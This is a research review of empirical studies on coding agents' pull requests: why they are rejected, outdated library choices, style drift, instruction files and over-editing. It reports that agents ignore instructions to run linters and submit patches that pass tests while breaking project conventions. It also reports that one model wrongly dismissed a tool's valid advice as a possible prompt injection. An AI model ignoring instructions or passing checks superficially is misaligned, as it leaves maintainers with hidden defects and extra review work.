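Objections to the code account for a small share in every column, and duplication alone accounts for at least as much in three of the four. In one of Alam's examples, an agent fixed an error in how a program stored data. The fix may have been good, but maintainers closed the pull request because another had already solved the problem.

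The columns differ considerably, even though all four samples come from the same dataset. Alam and colleagues found no explanation for 4% of their rejections, while Abujadallah and colleagues could not identify a clear reason for 49% of theirs. Leaving out Codex changes the mix, but the bigger difference may be how willing each team was to infer a reason. Alam's team followed links to other pull requests to see whether one had fixed the bug. In Abujadallah's study, a third researcher had to settle 93 of the 306 cases.

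Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 69% of the rejected agent pull requests and 62% of the rejected human ones. These cases are hard to interpret because a maintainer who dislikes a patch may close it without comment, but silence is too common for human pull requests to be treated as a verdict on machine-written code. When the unexplained cases are excluded, objections to the code make up between 10% and 30% of the remaining reasons. Some agents also close their own pull requests. Devin does so after a week without activity, and inactivity accounts for 32% of its rejections in the sample.

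Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, reduced the problem by keeping only pull requests on which a person had commented. Even then, only 36% of 353 rejections showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31% had causes such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33% had no visible reason.

Reviewers can also leave a correct patch unread because reviewing it looks like too much work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, who did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a patch. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these were missing, respondents were more likely to postpone the review or reject the patch.

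### Where the complaints about style went

None of the four studies has a category for coding style or outdated libraries. The nearest is Nakashima's "non-optimal design", which covers 0.9% of the rejected agent pull requests (five) and 5.5% of the rejected human ones (six). Yet METR's maintainers gave code quality as their reason for more than half of their refusals.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look because METR counted every request for changes as a refusal, while on GitHub such a request usually starts another round of work. If the agent or its user makes the changes, the pull request counts as merged, and the complaint appears only in the comments.

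Reviewers comment on the style and structure of AI-written code as well as on what it does. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers about code review, one participant recognised a pull request as entirely AI-written because it was not how the team did things. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort 19,007 review comments on agent pull requests. The largest group, 38.5%, was about what the code did, while 14% asked for simpler or less redundant code, 10.3% concerned style and formatting, and 10% asked for something to be undone or restored.

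Style comments were slightly more common on merged pull requests (10.6%) than on rejected ones (8.9%). Haider and Zimmermann take this to mean that reviewers will spend time on style when they think the logic is sound. The difference is weak evidence for this, because it is small and the model's labels matched a human's only 79% of the time. But the interpretation fits the other evidence. In a sample of 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found 28 that the agent had revised after feedback and 28 that reviewers had corrected with their own edits. These changes more often concerned missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's conventions than the core of the fix.

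Reviewers also tell agents about code that the project already has. Farrag searched 92,042 review comments for names of functions, files and other items that existed outside the proposed change, and found them in 6.5%. In one case, an agent had written documentation around one function, and the reviewer pointed to another that was more commonly used for the job. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software misses many such references. Human pull requests in the same projects drew similar comments, and Farrag found no robust difference between human and agent pull requests in this respect.

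A merge therefore doesn't show that the patch was acceptable when it arrived. Someone may have spent an hour making it so.

### After the merge

The best evidence that agents can write much more code without an obvious collapse in quality comes from a single mid-sized software firm, where He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026). In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told the developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order, and the firm labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

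He and colleagues found that reversals at the firm fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If the extra code had been bad, that share should have risen. They also found no sign that developers were fixing more bugs in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, although the data did not link each fix to the file it repaired. These findings count against the view that most AI patches that pass the tests soon cause trouble.

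This measure understates failures when the number of changes is growing, because reversals come after the changes they undo. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in March and reverses 50 of them in April, when its developers submit 1,250 more. Reversals make up 4% of April's total, even though 5% of March's changes failed. He and colleagues also report that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reversals, but this doesn't show whether AI-written changes were less likely to be reversed.

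Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. A merge at this firm in 2026 therefore involved less human judgment than a merge in 2024. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that merges and reversals do not always reveal defects or code that is hard to maintain.

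Code review has also become less thorough elsewhere, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per line fell by 64% on pull requests that used AI and by 54% on the rest. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author was typically eight percentage points lower when AI had helped write the code.

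The share of merged pull requests on GitHub that are later reversed varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found reversals within 90 days of a merge for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those by people. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Kraishan searched for commits that look like reversals and touch the file the pull request changed most. In a file that many people edit, such a commit may be undoing somebody else's work.

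*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked how long 854,139 lines of code lasted in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin works with less supervision, and when the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed its code changing sooner than human code. But a single edit often changes many lines in the same project. Once the researchers allowed for that, only three comparisons showed this, no more than chance would produce.

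Bad code can also last a long time, because programmers leave code alone when they are afraid to touch it or have forgotten it exists. The old-library patch to `fetch_name` would do well on all of these measures. It works, so nobody has a reason to revert or fix it, and its lines could stay unchanged for years, until the team tries to remove `oldhttp`.

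## Why do repair tools reach for outdated libraries?

A repair tool would have had little chance of detecting that `oldhttp` was unwelcome, since the library works and only the team's own history marks it as obsolete. Other outdated choices are easier to detect. A function's maintainers may have deprecated it, usually as a step towards removing it. Most programmers may have stopped using a library, or one project may have replaced a library that others still use. A patch can also specify an old version of a library that is otherwise current.

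| What is outdated | Example | What software can detect | What a colleague may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function that its authors have deprecated | `torch.lstsq` in PyTorch | The library's own warning, a compiler warning in languages such as Java, or a linter with a list of deprecated functions | Whether the project must still support old versions |
| A library that most programmers have left | `nose`, a Python test runner | A linter, if someone has written the rule | Which successor the project chose |
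| A library that only this project has replaced | `oldhttp` | Nothing, until the team writes its own lint rule | That the team replaced it, and why |
| An old version of a current library | NumPy 1.26.4 when 2.5.4 is out | A lookup in the registry, the online catalogue of released versions | Whether the team stays on the old version deliberately |

Meta's engineers named legacy libraries as a reason to reject automated patches, but nobody appears to have measured how often repair patches introduce them. Most of the evidence comes from code generation, where a model writes new code from a description or completes a half-written function. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) is closer to repair because it includes 156 tasks in which a model must update a deprecated call. However, the model is told the old function and its replacement, so the results don't show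 whether it would have avoided the old function unprompted.

### One deprecated call

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has a function for least squares, the calculation that fits a line to scattered points. Its developers have replaced this function twice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, trace the history: `torch.gels` gave way to `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, which gave way to `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. A patch that needs this calculation could contain either of these lines:

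```python
# deprecated since 2021
x = torch.lstsq(target, matrix).solution[:matrix.size(1)]

# current
x = torch.linalg.lstsq(matrix, target).solution
```

In PyTorch versions that still include it, `torch.lstsq` returns the right answer but prints a warning that `torch.linalg.lstsq` has replaced it and that a later version will remove it. A reviewer would ask for the newer call, because the older one will stop the project from upgrading PyTorch.

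The reviewer should also check the order of the arguments, because PyTorch reversed it. If a tool changes only the function's name, the code can still run but solve a different problem. Wang and colleagues overlook the reversal when they cite this pair as a move that left the parameters unchanged.

### Why the tests stay green

Tests of a program's results can't distinguish the two lines while both functions exist. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores the same generated code twice, first accepting deprecated functions that still work and then rejecting them. One method's success rate fell from 80% to 50%, so three in ten of its answers worked only because the old function still existed.

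The tests fail once the project upgrades to a library version without the function. That can take years, because many projects pin their libraries to an exact version. Whoever upgrades the library then has to rewrite every old call before the program will run again.

A team can catch outdated calls earlier by setting its test runner to treat warnings as errors, or by writing a test that looks for the old call. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test for seaborn, a library for drawing charts. When GPT-4o mini used the deprecated parameter `bw`, the test rejected the code with a message naming the two parameters that had replaced it. `oldhttp` issues no warning, so a team would catch it only if someone thought to write a test for it.

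### Where the old calls come from

A model can produce a deprecated function even if most of the code it learned from uses the replacement. Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries and searched public code for both. They found 9,022 functions that used the deprecated member of a pair and 19,103 that used the replacement. This is evidence against the simplest version of a common explanation, that models learn from more old code than new. However, the models' training data is older than this search and may have held a larger share of old code.

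The surrounding code seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues cut off each of those 28,125 functions just before the relevant call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, write the next line. Most completions used neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. Among those that used one of the two, 70–90% used the deprecated function when the original code had used it, but only 9–18% did when the original had used the replacement.

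The study's headline figure, that 25–38% of these completions used a deprecated function, therefore depends on its mix of old and new code. About a third of the prompts came from outdated functions. Repair tools often work in old files, so the higher range may be a better guide for them. But Wang and colleagues compared different functions rather than swapping old calls for new ones within the same function, so some of the contrast may come from other differences in the code.

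A model also knows nothing about releases after its training data ended unless someone supplies the information, but this cutoff doesn't explain everything either. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *LibEvoBench* on several years of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy releases, without letting them look anything up. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 percentage points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Accuracy on the changed functions fell towards the most recent versions, and closeness to the training cutoff did not account for the decline. One possible reason is that programmers have had less time to publish code that uses the latest versions.

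An agent with internet access could check the documentation, but it needs a reason to do so. Cipollone and colleagues point out that models tend to fall back on familiar functions that still run. Because these functions raise no error, the agent gets no signal that its knowledge is out of date.

### Which libraries and versions agents choose

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models systematically favor certain libraries and warned that they may overlook newer ones. Agents appear to choose from a wider range in real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, covering all kinds of work. Agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, but they added a new dependency, a library the project did not already rely on, in only 1.3% of pull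 requests.

The variety may come more from the 1,832 projects than from the agents, which mostly used libraries the projects already had. This keeps an agent from bringing in a library the team has never used, but it doesn't stop the agent from using `oldhttp`, which is still installed.

When agents do choose a version, they sometimes choose an old one. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), which also uses AIDev, reports that 2.5% of the versions agents chose had known security holes, compared with 1.6% of those people chose. In most of these cases, a fixed version was already available. Upgrading to it required a major version change, the kind most likely to break other code, for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 13% of people's. This suggests the agents' versions were further behind.

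Newer agents still choose outdated libraries when they rely on memory. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 short feature requests, three times each, and checked whether the library versions the agents declared allowed the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 29% of the runs in which it declared the library in question, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

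More than half of those cases came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. It has no command for fetching the latest version of a component, so both agents filled in version numbers from memory in every run. For example, they specified version 4 of a common component when version 7 was out. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose a stale version in the Python or JavaScript tasks, mainly because they used install commands that look up the latest release.

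### Supplying documentation or recent code

A short description of a library change is often not enough for a model to write code that runs, but fuller documentation helps. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 small or older models on 270 changes to Python libraries. Given only a description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 75% of their answers, and 43% of those answers ran. With the full documentation, adoption rose to 93% and the share that ran rose to 66%. Having the models reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran by another 11 percentage points.

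The gains were smaller for stronger models. Misra and colleagues set 328 problems, each tied to a particular version of a library, and the leading models of the time solved about half. Giving GPT-4.1 the documentation raised its score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Cipollone and colleagues found that describing the required function added 10 to 20 points, but stating the library's version added nothing. Telling a repair tool which version a project uses may therefore help little unless the tool also reads the documentation for that version.

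Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, used 300 programming tasks to test a system that combines documentation with automatic checks. Errors involving deprecated libraries fell from 49 to 31 for GPT-5 and from 102 to 40 for Mistral. Much of the improvement came from the documentation. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system reduced library errors of all kinds from 196 to 114, but only to 177 without the documentation.

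Public documentation can't show that a team has replaced `oldhttp`, but the project's recent code or a line in a repository instruction file could. Wang and colleagues' low rates of outdated calls after up-to-date code suggest that showing the tool recent examples might help, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. It could also backfire in an old codebase, where a search for examples may return mostly old calls.

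### Banning old calls

A lint rule turns what a colleague knows into something a tool can check. In Ruff, a linter for Python, a team can ban a library and attach an explanation:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"oldhttp".msg = "Use http instead, so that requests are logged."
```

Once the team enables the rule, an agent that runs the linter sees the message and can try again. The team would need to exempt the neglected module that still depends on `oldhttp`.

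The closest test of such a ban is YUL, a tool from Sharma and colleagues. When an agent tries to write down a library version, YUL looks up the latest release. If the agent's version is stale, YUL blocks the edit and gives the agent the version to use. This corrected 39 of 42 stale runs for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. A ban on an old function may be harder to satisfy, because the agent may have to rewrite the code around the call rather than just change a version number.

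How the message reaches the agent also matters. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's advice as a possible prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it, and once rejected version 7 of a component as nonexistent. Opus did not treat the advice as suspicious. Its software labelled the message as coming from a check the user had installed, while DeepSeek's software presented it as an unexplained error.

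Wang and colleagues tried a more forceful method on six open models. When a completion contains a deprecated function, their software substitutes the new name and has the model rewrite the rest of the line. This removed the old function in 85% to nearly 100% of cases, but only 31–48% of the resulting lines matched what the programmer had written. Wrong arguments were a common fault, and `torch.lstsq` is an example of how damaging they can be.

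### Changing the model

Developers could remove deprecated calls from the training data and retrain the model, but they would have to do this repeatedly as libraries deprecate more functions. Model editing takes less work. It adjusts a small part of a trained model to change one piece of knowledge. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten editing methods on three small open models and introduces an improved method that takes about four seconds per edit.

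After editing, the models produced the current function in 98–99% of the cases used for the edit and in 74–84% of cases with different surrounding code. The edits also affected completions unrelated to the edited function, where the share with the expected function fell from 99% to 86–88% for two of the models and from 86% to 80% for the third.

Wang's substitution method did better than editing when the surrounding code changed, producing the current function about 97% of the time, and it barely affected unrelated completions. Editing got the whole line right much more often in the cases used for the edit, but not when the surrounding code changed. Substitution or a lint rule looks safer for a team that can list the functions it wants to avoid.

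*ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to follow notes in its prompt about library changes. The model doesn't have to memorise each change, but someone still has to supply the right note.

### When the older library is the right choice

Suppose the bug is in the neglected module that still uses `oldhttp`. A fix that uses the new library would leave the module with two ways to make a request, perhaps with different timeouts and error messages. Converting the whole module would avoid the inconsistency but bury a small repair in a large patch that nobody requested. A reviewer might reasonably prefer a fix that uses `oldhttp` and leaves the conversion for a separate patch.

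Compatibility can also require old code. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, both agents usually chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7, because newer Kotlin releases no longer supported that Java version. Under YUL's rule, such a choice is stale. In the Android tasks, updated code must also keep working on older versions of Android, which may lack the recommended replacement.

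## When does a fix break a project's style?

Besides its choice of libraries, a project has conventions for spacing, names, and which part of the program handles an error. A fix can break any of these conventions, but software detects some violations far more easily than others.

### Four layers of style

The most superficial layer of a project's style is layout, such as spacing and line breaks, which a program called a formatter can set automatically. The second layer is the rules a linter can check, such as requiring a description for every function. The third is naming and idiom, meaning the words a team uses for things and its usual way of writing common operations. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, point out that gofmt, the formatter for the Go language, ends many arguments about layout but doesn't cover names. The deepest layer is design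 conventions, such as where to handle errors and which existing helper function to reuse.

Suppose that the project behind `fetch_name` has a helper called `read_body`. It strips the spaces from a reply's body and returns `None` if nothing is left. Every other function calls this helper and stores the result as `body`. A repair tool fixes the crash like this:

```python
def fetch_name(user_id, timeout=10):
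    reply = http.get(f"/users/{user_id}", timeout=timeout)
    payload = reply.body.strip()
    if not payload:
        return None
    return parse(payload)["name"]
```

The tests pass, the formatter has nothing to change, and a linter with ordinary rules has nothing to report. But `payload` is a new word for what the team calls `body`, and the patch repeats work that `read_body` already does. If the team later decides that a reply containing only `{}` also counts as empty, it will update the helper and probably miss this copy. A reviewer would ask for this instead:

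```python
    body = read_body(reply)
    if body is None:
        return None
    return parse(body)["name"]
```

Design conventions often affect correctness. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to `lock()`, a function in the web framework Django that tries to reserve a file. Django's convention was to catch only the error that means the file is busy. An agent's patch caught a much broader class of errors, so an unrelated fault could look like a busy file.

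### Measuring drift

Counting linter violations is easy and repeatable, but a linter would find none in the `payload` patch. A standard set of rules may also differ from the project's own. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 written rules from 12 Python projects and found that only 12 of the rules closely resembled a rule in another project.

Another approach measures how surprising a patch is compared with the project's existing code. A language model trained on that code estimates the probability *p* of each token (a name or symbol) from the tokens around it. The token's surprise is −log₂ *p*, and the average over the patch measures how far it is from the existing code. If the model gives `body` a probability of 1/2 and `payload` 1/64, `body` has a surprise of one bit and `payload` six. Researchers call predictable code "natural", and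 Allamanis and colleagues named their tool Naturalize. It infers naming and formatting conventions from a codebase, so nobody has to write them down first. They cite an estimate that names make up about 70% of the tokens in source code, so a tool that checks only formatting would miss a lot.

Statistical distance treats whatever is common as correct. In a codebase full of outdated code, a patch in the style the team now wants would score as unusual. A patch can also score high because it does something new, and the score alone doesn't separate this from style drift.

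*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a tool that also looks for counterexamples. A language model proposes a convention, and RepoNorm searches for the code that the convention should cover and checks whether that code follows it. In Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, the model first proposed that every function that reduces a list to one value returns a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. `sum` and `join` don't do this, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to functions that pick out one item, such as `first` and `max`. In a sample of the conventions RepoNorm accepted, 86% were right.

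Researchers can also compare a patch with the reference patch, but this penalises good fixes that solve the problem differently. The reference patch may itself break the project's style, since Yu and colleagues found merged human patches that broke their project's design conventions.

Human ratings can cover all four layers, but they are expensive and mix style with everything else a reviewer notices. METR's code-quality category, for example, doesn't separate style drift from verbose code.

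### Do people prefer code that follows the rules?

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Vibe Checker*, compared how well 31 language models follow instructions about how code should be written. The researchers devised 30 instructions, mostly from a linter's rules, and software to check each one. The instructions cover coding style (nine), code logic (nine), documentation (six), error handling (four) and the choice of libraries (two). Each of 2,195 programming problems came with five of these instructions.

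When the models received all five instructions at once, even the best followed all of them on only 47% of practical tasks and 41% of contest problems. The instructions also lowered the average pass rate by roughly 6% of its original value.

Zhong and colleagues then compared these scores with ratings based on more than 800,000 votes on coding questions from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Instruction following predicted the models' ranking better than test success did for practical tasks, but worse for contest problems. A weighted mix of the two scores predicted the ranking best in both cases.

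The mix did well partly because Zhong and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest correlation. They could put all the weight on one score, so the mix could never do worse than the best single score. The comparison is also between whole models, so it doesn't show that a programmer would prefer a particular patch because it obeys a rule. The voters had not asked for these rules, and models that follow instructions well may be popular for other reasons.

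### How agents' code differs from the project's

An early comparison, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), classified the style differences between model-written and human-written Python. The models' code was often poorly formatted, missed chances to use basic built-in functions and made little use of Python's more advanced syntax.

Newer models do much better on general Python style. Dang and colleagues had agents prepare a full pull request for each of 500 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the condition, the agents received either a link to the project's documentation with an instruction to consult it, or a local file containing the rules. The table shows the share of applicable rules the agents followed, averaged over four models working in the agent framework OpenHands.

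| Type of rule | With a link to the documentation | With the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
| Specialised changes | 73% | 69% |
| Tests and test style | 71% | 75% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63% | 90% |
| Documentation | 62% | 63% |
| Code quality, such as passing the project's linters | 42% | 54% |
| Pull request and release information | 40% | 59% |
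| Disclosure and other rules on AI use | 21% | 31% |

Across two agent frameworks, agents given only a link broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Many of those rules concern paperwork or procedure, so the figure doesn't measure style drift. In runs that fixed the bug, about half the violations were in how the agent worked, such as not running the test suite before committing. The rules also came from the projects' latest documentation, while the tasks started from older code, so some rules may be newer than the code.

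Agents and people also write tests differently. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes in which 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock is a stand-in for part of a program, like the server in the `fetch_name` test. More mocks are not necessarily worse, but a team that prefers to test against real components would notice them.

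Yu and colleagues extracted design conventions from past review discussions, left out simple style rules, and linked 1,787 conventions to 495 issues. Three language models voted on whether each agent's patch respected them. On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests 70–77% of the time, but only 36–45% of their passing patches respected every convention that applied. The rest either broke a convention or had none that applied. Of all the patches, passing or not, 36–43% broke at least one convention. The model judges agreed with human experts in about 81% of sampled cases, so these figures are approximate.

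Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether a patch passed the tests and whether it followed the project's conventions. *SWE-Gate*, which checks reviewers' requests with additional tests instead of model judges, found that 221 of 644 passing patches (34%) failed those tests.

### Why drift happens

Agents seem to default to the most common way of writing code. Giving them the rules barely changed their score for language and framework style, which suggests that they already write ordinary Python well. They go wrong when a project's conventions are unusual. Django tells contributors to check true-or-false values with `assertIs`, but in one of Dang's examples an agent used the more familiar `assertTrue` in a patch that passed every test.

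Agents also see only part of a project. When agents in Dang's study had a link to the documentation and were told to open it, they tried to in only 29% of runs and retrieved any of the rules in only 13%. Other conventions exist only in old review comments or in the code itself, so an agent that reads all the documentation will still miss them.

However, an agent can have the relevant code in view and still not see that it applies. One task described by He and colleagues involves Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. The existing function repairs certain malformed characters and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent adding a way to process text in chunks kept this repair in the existing function, as the task required, but left it out of the new code. The patch passed all 18 functional checks. Similarly, when Dang's agents had the rules in a local file, they opened it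 in 92% of runs but still broke about a third of the rules that applied.

### Does it help to write the conventions down?

Many teams now keep an instruction file in their repository, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of a session. The best-known evaluations found little benefit from these files, but they measured whether the code passed its tests, and instructions about style should help most with other aspects of the code.

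Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*Evaluating AGENTS.md*, 2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects that had such files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files generated by language models lowered it by about 2 points, also within chance, and raised costs by 23%. The agents did follow instructions. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

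*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents failed because they implemented something badly, not because they lacked a fact that the file could have supplied.

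Studies that measure conventions do find gains. He et al. gave three smaller models 121 tasks, with and without the conventions RepoNorm had collected. The conventions had the largest effect on contribution requirements, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, comments about changes, style and type labels.

| Model | No added guidance | General documentation | RepoNorm's conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
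| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 35% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25% | 26% | 33% |

General documentation generated by a tool called CodeWiki made little difference, so the agents benefited more from explicit requirements than from extra background. But even with RepoNorm, the best model passed all the tests and met every applicable convention on only 10 of the 121 tasks, up from four. The models also passed the functional tests more often, but the increase was not statistically significant.

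Advice about design can reduce style violations but make patches fail more tests. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the conventions relevant to each issue and asked them to revise their patches, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches with a violation fell from 37% to 31%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 40% to 35%. GPT-5 passed more tests after revising, but every other model tested passed fewer, so some of the revisions evidently broke working code.

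Voria and colleagues checked whether agents follow the instruction files in real projects. They turned 2,053 instructions into small programs and ran them on agents' commits. The agents followed 54% of the instructions every time and 37% never. Small samples could exaggerate this split, since half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and a quarter had only one, which can only score 0% or 100%. But the split persisted among instructions with at least five commits. A bigger problem is that about three in ten of the checking programs in a sample did not test the instruction properly. Often they treated an example in the file as a literal requirement, which would make agents look less compliant than they were. The study also had no comparison group without an instruction file, so it can't show how many of these instructions the agents would have followed anyway.

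### Are style complaints trivial?

One could object that style doesn't deserve a reviewer's time because it is either a matter of taste or a job for software. The evidence mostly supports this objection for layout and simple lint rules. Agents already follow most general style rules, and Dang's checkers audit a finished run in about a fifth of a second. The developers in Tao's survey gave less weight to style and naming than to bugs.

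But a check helps only if the agent acts on it, and the agent in METR's pilot usually left linting, formatting or type errors despite instructions to run the linter. Checkers are also harder to write for the deeper layers. Dang and colleagues classify 64% of their checkers as approximations of the written rule, and *SWE-Gate* could test for reviewers' objections only because a reviewer had already raised them.

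Defenders of conventions argue that consistent code makes mistakes easier to see. If every function reads replies through `read_body`, a reviewer will notice a line that uses `reply.body` directly, but the same line would look normal in a project with five ways of reading a reply. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by planting errors in consistent and inconsistent code and asking reviewers to find them. Allamanis and colleagues cite related research showing that good names help people understand code, but it does not settle whether consistency helps reviewers see mistakes.

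Some design conventions prevent bugs, which is the better argument for following them. The agents that ignored the conventions in `lock()` and Tiktoken left code that could mishandle real errors, and the tests caught neither problem. A name like `payload` does no damage by itself, but small mismatches can still make extra work, as they did for the Google developers who retyped FlowAgent's fixes in their own style.

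## How much of a patch is unnecessary?

The developers Tao and colleagues surveyed minded unnecessary changes more than the size of a patch. Over-editing is a model's tendency to change more code than the task requires. To measure it, researchers have to identify which changes the fix didn't need, and they can't do that by counting changed lines.

### Why counting lines misleads

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems with the developers' reference patches for the same SWE-bench Verified tasks. Every system changed more lines than the developers had, and the median system changed 122% more.

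Some of the lines that systems changed had nothing to do with the fix. Four systems changed more than eleven times as many lines as the developers did, and these four also left test edits or bug-reproduction scripts in their patches most often. The highest rate was 320 of one system's 341 successful patches.

The size comparison also depends on what else the human patches changed. *MemRepair* (2026) presents an agent that repairs security holes. On large C++ projects, its patches changed 24 lines on average, while human patches changed 70 because developers often tidied or restructured code in the same patch. On a set of memory-safety bugs, the agent wrote 17 lines and the humans wrote 10, because the agent tended to add redundant checks.

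Line counts also give every line the same weight. The timeout patch to `fetch_name` is barely longer than the bare guard, but it could do far more harm. In *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators chose the more reasonable of two passing patches for each of 50 bugs. In cases picked because the measures of patch size disagreed, the number of changed lines predicted the annotators' choices about as well as chance. Edit distance, here the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, still predicted them well. But edit distance can't distinguish a necessary rewrite from an unnecessary one.

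### Removing one block at a time

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a study from Microsoft, take patches apart to see which pieces the tests depend on. They start with a patch that passes and proceed as follows:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and note which step wrote each line of the final patch.
2. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file. Two runs with a single unchanged line between them count as one block, and so does a whole new file.
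3. Restore one block to its original state, keep the rest of the patch, and rerun the task's tests.
4. Count the block as needed if any test fails and as unneeded if they all pass. Then put it back and try the next one.

The patch's score is its necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

A score of 1 means that removing any single block makes a test fail.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a function called `parse_date()`, which should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. The task's test checks that one case, and the developer's fix adds two lines. Suppose an agent submits a patch with four blocks:

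| Block | What the agent was doing when it wrote the block | Tests without the block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on the type of the input | Investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
| A line that logs debugging information | Investigating | Pass | Unneeded |
| The fix for the empty string | Fixing the bug | Fail | Needed |
| A new name for a local variable | Polishing the fix | Pass | Unneeded |

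One block in four is needed, so the necessity precision is 25%. The agent also wrote a script to reproduce the error, but deleted it before finishing, so the script doesn't count.

The method can count too little or too much of a patch as unnecessary. In the timeout patch, only one unchanged line separates the altered `timeout` from the new guard, so the two edits form a single block. Removing that block brings back the crash, so the patch scores 100% despite the unwanted change. If a patch instead adds two checks, either of which would prevent the crash, the tests still pass when each check is removed on its own. Both checks then count as unnecessary, although one of them has to stay.

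### What agents add

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 passing patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot CLI coding agent. 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified, and the other 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages that mostly involve building features.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, which is close to Luo's figure. But this ratio compares everything the agent wrote, including tests, with the developers' source code alone. When Goel and colleagues left out test files, the ratio fell to 1.09. For code alone it was 0.86, so the median model changed less code than the developers.

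The researchers counted as extra every edit to a test file and every other block that was not needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code.

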